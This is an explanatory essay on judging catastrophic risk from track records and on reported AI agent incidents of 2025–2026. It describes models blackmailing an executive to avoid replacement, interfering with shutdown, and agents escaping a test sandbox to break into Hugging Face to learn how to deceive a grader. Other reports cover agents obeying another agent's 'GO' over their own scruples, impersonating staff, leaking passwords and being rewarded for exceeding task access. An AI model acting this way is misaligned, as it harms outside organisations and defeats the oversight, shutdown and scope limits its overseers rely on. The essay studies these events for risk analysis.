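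The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two calculations in *The Precipice* (2020). An error as large as Castle Bravo's, a factor of 2.5, would have eliminated the narrowest margin in the ignition calculation, but it would not have mattered at the temperatures a real bomb could reach, where the margin was far wider.

### What a record without failures can prove

For most inventions nobody can do a calculation like Teller and Konopinski's, so people rely on the record. Suppose n independent inventions have all proved safe. If each had a probability p of causing a disaster, the chance of seeing no disasters would be (1 − p)ⁿ. A value of p that makes this chance less than 5 per cent is hard to reconcile with the record. The 95 per cent upper bound is therefore the value at which

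(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A record of 1,000 safe inventions puts an upper bound of about 0.3 per cent on the rate of disaster. For the 338 parasitoids in Latin America, the bound is 0.9 per cent, or about 2 per cent if we count only the 43 per cent known to have established themselves.

The true rate may be far below the upper bound of 0.3 per cent, or even zero. But if the disaster could kill everyone, that bound is too high to be reassuring, and lowering it to one in a million would take 3 million safe inventions.

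The cases also have to be independent. A million refrigerators containing Freon 12 are a million tests of whether the gas poisons people in kitchens, but only one test of whether it damages the ozone layer. Similarly, a million trouble-free conversations with one chatbot would provide little evidence about a flaw that appears only when the chatbot's owner gives it control of a company's accounts.

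The problem is bigger if the next case differs in kind from the earlier ones. Of the 452 foreign invertebrates in van Lenteren and Bueno's count, only one was harmful, so someone who knew about nothing else might put the risk from the next import at about 0.2 per cent. That would be a sensible estimate if the import were another wasp, but adding more wasps to the record would only make it more precise, and it would still be useless for a mongoose.

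The record cannot include a disaster that killed everyone, because no one would be left to write it. If people on many planets made 100 inventions per planet, and each invention had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone on its planet, only about 0.6 per cent of the planets would still be inhabited (0.95¹⁰⁰). Historians on those planets would all find a record of 100 inventions without an extinction, just as they would if the inventions had carried no such risk. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010, and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of events that would have prevented them from existing.

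Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Teruji Thomas argued in "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow" (2024) that survival is still evidence of low risk, because people are more likely to survive if the risk is low. Smaller disasters also leave survivors who can record them. If a technology capable of killing everyone would usually kill thousands first, a record without such accidents is reassuring, though it is less reassuring for a danger that would give no such warning.

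### Which record applies to AI

Statisticians call the set of past cases used to judge a new one its reference class. People can disagree about which class to use because any case belongs to many. AI, for example, can be classed as one more technology or as the first invention that makes its own plans.

The best argument for treating AI as one more technology is that people are poor judges of what makes their own case special. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a team in the 1970s that expected to finish a textbook in about two years. One member knew that similar teams had taken at least seven years and that about 40 per cent had never finished, but he had not thought to apply this to his own team. The book took eight more years. Every major technology has been new in some important way, so if novelty were reason enough to disregard earlier technologies, nobody could ever learn from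 them. In the 1960s, people already feared computers for being fast, learning and surprising their makers. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and expect society to adapt to it in a similar way.

The best argument for putting AI in a class of its own is that earlier inventions may have been manageable because they were passive. When one of them caused trouble, people could usually study the fault and correct it, and the invention, like the Morris worm, did nothing to get around the correction. If that passivity is what kept past inventions under control, even a thousand such cases don't show that a system without it would stay under control.

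Such a class would have hardly any members, so any estimate of its failure rate would be a guess. The closest precedents are organisations that people create to serve them. Governments build armies for their own protection, but the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups around the world between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. The soldiers and other officials who led these attempts had human ambitions that a machine may lack, and most armies obey their governments most of the time. Still, the coups show that something built for a purpose may not obey if it can make plans.

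Nobody has to choose one class with complete confidence. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that AI belongs with ordinary technology, where the risk of disaster is 0.3 per cent, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it belongs with planners, where the risk is 20 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how the two views combine:

0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.27%

Nearly all of this risk comes from the class that the person considers unlikely. Finding another 9,000 safe inventions would cut the ordinary risk to 0.03 per cent, but the total only to about 2.03 per cent. Evidence of how AI agents behave when something blocks their way would matter much more, because it could change both the 10 per cent and 20 per cent estimates.

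## What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 researchers tested how agents behave when something blocks their way, mostly by putting language models into invented situations and counting what they did. In 2026 agents also broke into real computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. These incidents were not staged, but they are harder to interpret than the experiments, because the researchers chose the experimental conditions and repeated them.

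### Agents facing replacement

In the best-known of these experiments, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave each of 16 models from several developers control of email at a fictional company and the goal of promoting American industry. The model then came across messages saying that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a model that had a different goal, and others showing that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

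The agents resorted to blackmail without being asked to, but did so very rarely when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between goals. This fits the idea that avoiding replacement is an instrumental goal. Explicit instructions not to do such things made them less common but did not eliminate them.

The experiment can be criticised as contrived. The researchers acknowledged that they had closed off most of the milder options, and they knew of no such case in real use. In one version, they had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent where it wrote that the situation was a test. A test that a model can recognise may therefore understate what the model would do elsewhere.

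Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards never resort to blackmail in this experiment. This is progress on one kind of behaviour, but developers can train a model to avoid a scenario they know about. In 2026, later Claude models did other things that nobody had told them to do.

### Agents facing shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, tested whether models would allow a shutdown. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of easy maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for another problem. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 out of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 out of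 100.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous because they told the model to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, without saying which mattered more. When they stated that accepting the shutdown came first, the models they tried stopped resisting. They concluded that the cause was confusion about priorities and not a drive to survive.

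Schlatter and colleagues then tested more models with clearer instructions, which usually reduced the interference but did not always end it. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all interfered in some runs, and the highest rate in any version of the test was 97 per cent.

Ambiguous instructions probably explain much of the original result. But owners often give instructions without saying which takes priority, so this explanation does little to defend the claim that a machine can always be stopped. The experiment also put the shutdown mechanism within the model's reach, whereas a switch that an agent cannot touch works however badly its owner words the instructions.

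### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software: GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, and a research model it did not plan to release. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and tells it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that block hacking in its products to find the limit of what the models could do.

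The company relied on isolation instead. Each agent ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access and could get the software it needed from an internal store, according to OpenAI's technical report. The designers assumed that the agents could not reach the outside world or one another. They also wrongly assumed that every task had a solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw.

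OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days they spent at the company studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The transcripts include the reasoning that each agent wrote before it acted. Statements here that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something describe this written reasoning, which may not fully explain what the network did.

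#### From a request for help to a break-in

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on 7 and 8 July. One concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same software store, and left a note there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out the correct flags from published information about the test. But they had read that a grader would check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so an agent could have handed in its flag on the first day for full marks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

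The agents were looking for records of earlier attempts at the test in the data that Hugging Face hosts. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face passwords that people had left exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon hundreds of agents were taking part in a break-in, and some were assigning work to others. About 700 took part in total. They ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and copied four private collections of code. About 95 per cent of these agents were running the research model, and the rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol.

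#### METR's reading of the motive

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, more than to steal answers. They had software classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
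| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The classifications are rough. The investigators had no time to check them in detail, and the software that made them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They warn that it made mistakes and that its output tended to reflect the point of view of the agents it was analyzing. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, although they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. A reader quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, an online discussion of the findings, called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access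 air-crash investigators get.

The evidence that the agents knew they were exceeding their task is stronger, because many wrote it down. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One agent proposed emailing the owner of some data to ask for access, and another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human to what others were doing, but none did.

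Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. This is compatible with METR's reading that the agents were trying to get a passing grade and that the harm to Hugging Face was incidental.

#### Obedience and self-preservation

The agents disobeyed their instructions to use only the specified flaw. Someone defending the claim that machines do what they are told can reply that the agents were also told to get the flag, and that everything they did served that order. This is Arthur Samuel's argument about subsidiary intentions. It fits many of the agents, but it fits less well when agents helped others to their own disadvantage.

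Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own programs or make their tasks impossible to finish, because the results might help the others. Other agents persuaded one that still had a great deal of computing time left to end its run early, and it wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others hesitated to give up their remaining time. The agents do not seem to have had a simple drive to survive, since many were willing to trade away their own continuation, even though they were persistent about the test and sometimes about the group.

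Obedience could also make matters worse. One agent stopped because it recognised that it should not harm real systems. Another agent, which had no authority to give it orders, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

#### How people found and stopped it

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It cut off the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

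OpenAI's own monitoring flagged unusual activity on its internal systems on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. By then agents had gained administrator access to a cluster of the company's research computers. The next day OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, exchanged findings with Hugging Face and realised that both companies were investigating the same agents. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July.

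Much of the attack had already ended by accident early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all those the investigators identified as the main coordinators. The investigators think an outside process probably shut the agents down, but nobody has explained why.

People had warnings early enough to intervene but, as at Knight Capital, nobody had a clear rule for when to stop. An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same, and those on call advised there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the software store. Staff repaired it, closed the gaps they knew of and restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company "missed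 and failed to act on" several such signs.

The agents did not defeat an off-switch. OpenAI stopped the tests within about a day of understanding what was happening, and it reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by 23 July. It had missed one version, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic blamed failures in the testing environment, according to *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026). The security experts Simmons consulted concluded that organisations need tighter controls on what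 agents may access. A week later, *Meta AI Agent Hacked Company During Security Test* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Meta was investigating a similar case of its own.

*UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reviewed its own records and found 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents in security tests with permissive rules and real outside systems. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) says that agents acted without authorisation on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

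In October, agents repeatedly probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a set of hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, published on andreyex.ru, reports that the company Trajectory Labs had asked agents for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, to see how they would handle an impossible task. The company repeatedly told them never to stop or give up, but did not directly tell them to hack anything. On 20 October, about 40 agents began looking for administrators' passwords and private grading records on the live site.

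Epoch AI responded by giving the agents a decoy to explore and a channel for writing to its staff. In three hours the agents sent 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages to staff, and some impersonated employees. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real site. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. If the claim is correct, models from at least four developers had by then acted outside their tasks on real systems.

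AI agents have also caused less dramatic failures in ordinary office work. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two cases from NordLayer, a security company. In one, a project's instructions pointed a coding assistant to a file that held the password it needed along with several others. The assistant sent the whole file to an outside AI service in 10 sessions over three weeks. In the other, an assistant's official connection could not open some company documents, so an employee asked whether there was another way in, and the assistant confirmed that there was. NordLayer has an interest in publicising such cases, but neither required a clever or determined machine. In the first, somebody had stored too many passwords in one place, and in the second, an employee wanted to get round a restriction.

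### How common these incidents are

In the UK institute's tests, agents took no unauthorised action on the live internet in 112 of 122 runs. They did in the other 10, or about 8 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate for those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14 per cent. The rate does not apply to a mail assistant, because these agents were taking part in hacking tests under permissive rules.

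OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents in its July tests. The 700 that attacked Hugging Face would be 3.5 per cent of 20,000 agents, or 1.4 per cent of 50,000. Anthropic's agents alone carry out vast numbers of actions for customers every day, and Cross counts only five known cases of agents reaching outside organisations from a test, which three companies disclosed in July and August. This count includes only cases that companies detected and chose to announce, so the true number is probably higher.

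Behaviour also depended heavily on circumstances, so a model that behaves well in nearly every run overall can still misbehave in nearly every run of a particular kind. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other.

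This makes a low error rate less reassuring. If 700 agents had each independently had a 3 per cent chance of joining an attack, about 21 would have joined. But these agents were mostly copies of one model, facing similar obstacles and reading the same messages, so they tended to go wrong together.

### Setup errors and actions nobody ordered

One reading of these events is that people set up a tool badly. OpenAI removed its usual filters, gave agents impossible tasks, connected them all to one store and did not act on the warnings. Trajectory Labs told its agents never to give up. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, which is consistent with carelessness. On this reading, the remedy is better engineering, and the agents' reasoning matters only as a symptom of the fault.

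The other reading is that the agents chose actions nobody had ordered. The sandbox had gaps, but those don't explain why the agents looked for passwords. The agents also found ways around several separate obstacles, divided the work, and continued after noting that it was out of scope. If the sandbox had had a different gap, they might have gone somewhere else.

Both explanations can be true of the July attack, and a description of how the sandbox was built cannot settle how much each contributed. Researchers could investigate this by rerunning the tests with the same model and changing one thing at a time: making every task solvable, adding a clear ban on touching outside systems, or giving the agent a way to report a broken task. If the attacks stopped after any of these changes, the setup was most of the problem. If agents still touched outside systems despite a clear ban and an honest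 way to stop, it would be hard to blame the setup.

OpenAI has done a little of this by testing how often a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. That is good evidence for the first reading, though the results are preliminary and come from the company itself. It also took only one agent to find the way in, and a hundredfold reduction would still have left about 7 of the 700 attackers.

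OpenAI found that attempts to probe beyond the task became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model, and that some of these attempts had earned reward. In one case, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no proper way to do so. It took control of more of the computer than its task allowed, changed the time and got the reward. Rewarding this behavior was a human error, but engineers can't fix it the way they would close a gap in a sandbox, because the model carries habits learned in training into other tasks.

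According to The Decoder, METR said after the attack that a full inquiry should establish, among other things, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. The August investigation did not cover these questions. The investigators also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away. This was a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders cannot yet do the experiments that would best separate the two readings.

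### How developers responded

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and held back its largest planned training run. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever those models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

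The company is also changing what it rewards in training, so that models learn to recognise a broken task and then stop or ask for help, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. It eventually wants monitoring systems to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. Anthropic's response to its own incidents focused more on the testing environment, but by the end of November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was saying that it had delayed a new model.

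OpenAI's language changed as well. In 2023 Sam Altman had described GPT-4 as a tool. In July OpenAI described the models as pursuing a solution to the test. By late August it was calling the incident a "warning shot" and saying that agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". One of the outside investigators also called it a warning shot in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that it might be the last such warning.

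A company may benefit from describing its machine as acting by itself, because this makes the machine sound more impressive and the company less at fault. Andrew Ferguson made this point as part of his complaint in September, when he insisted that the agents had carried out instructions. But OpenAI did not use such language to disclaim responsibility. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that developers must keep their systems under meaningful human control.

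People now call AI a "tool" mainly when discussing jobs or blame. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in 2025 that AI was not a tool, but in the spring of 2026 he tried to reassure workers by describing agents as instruments.
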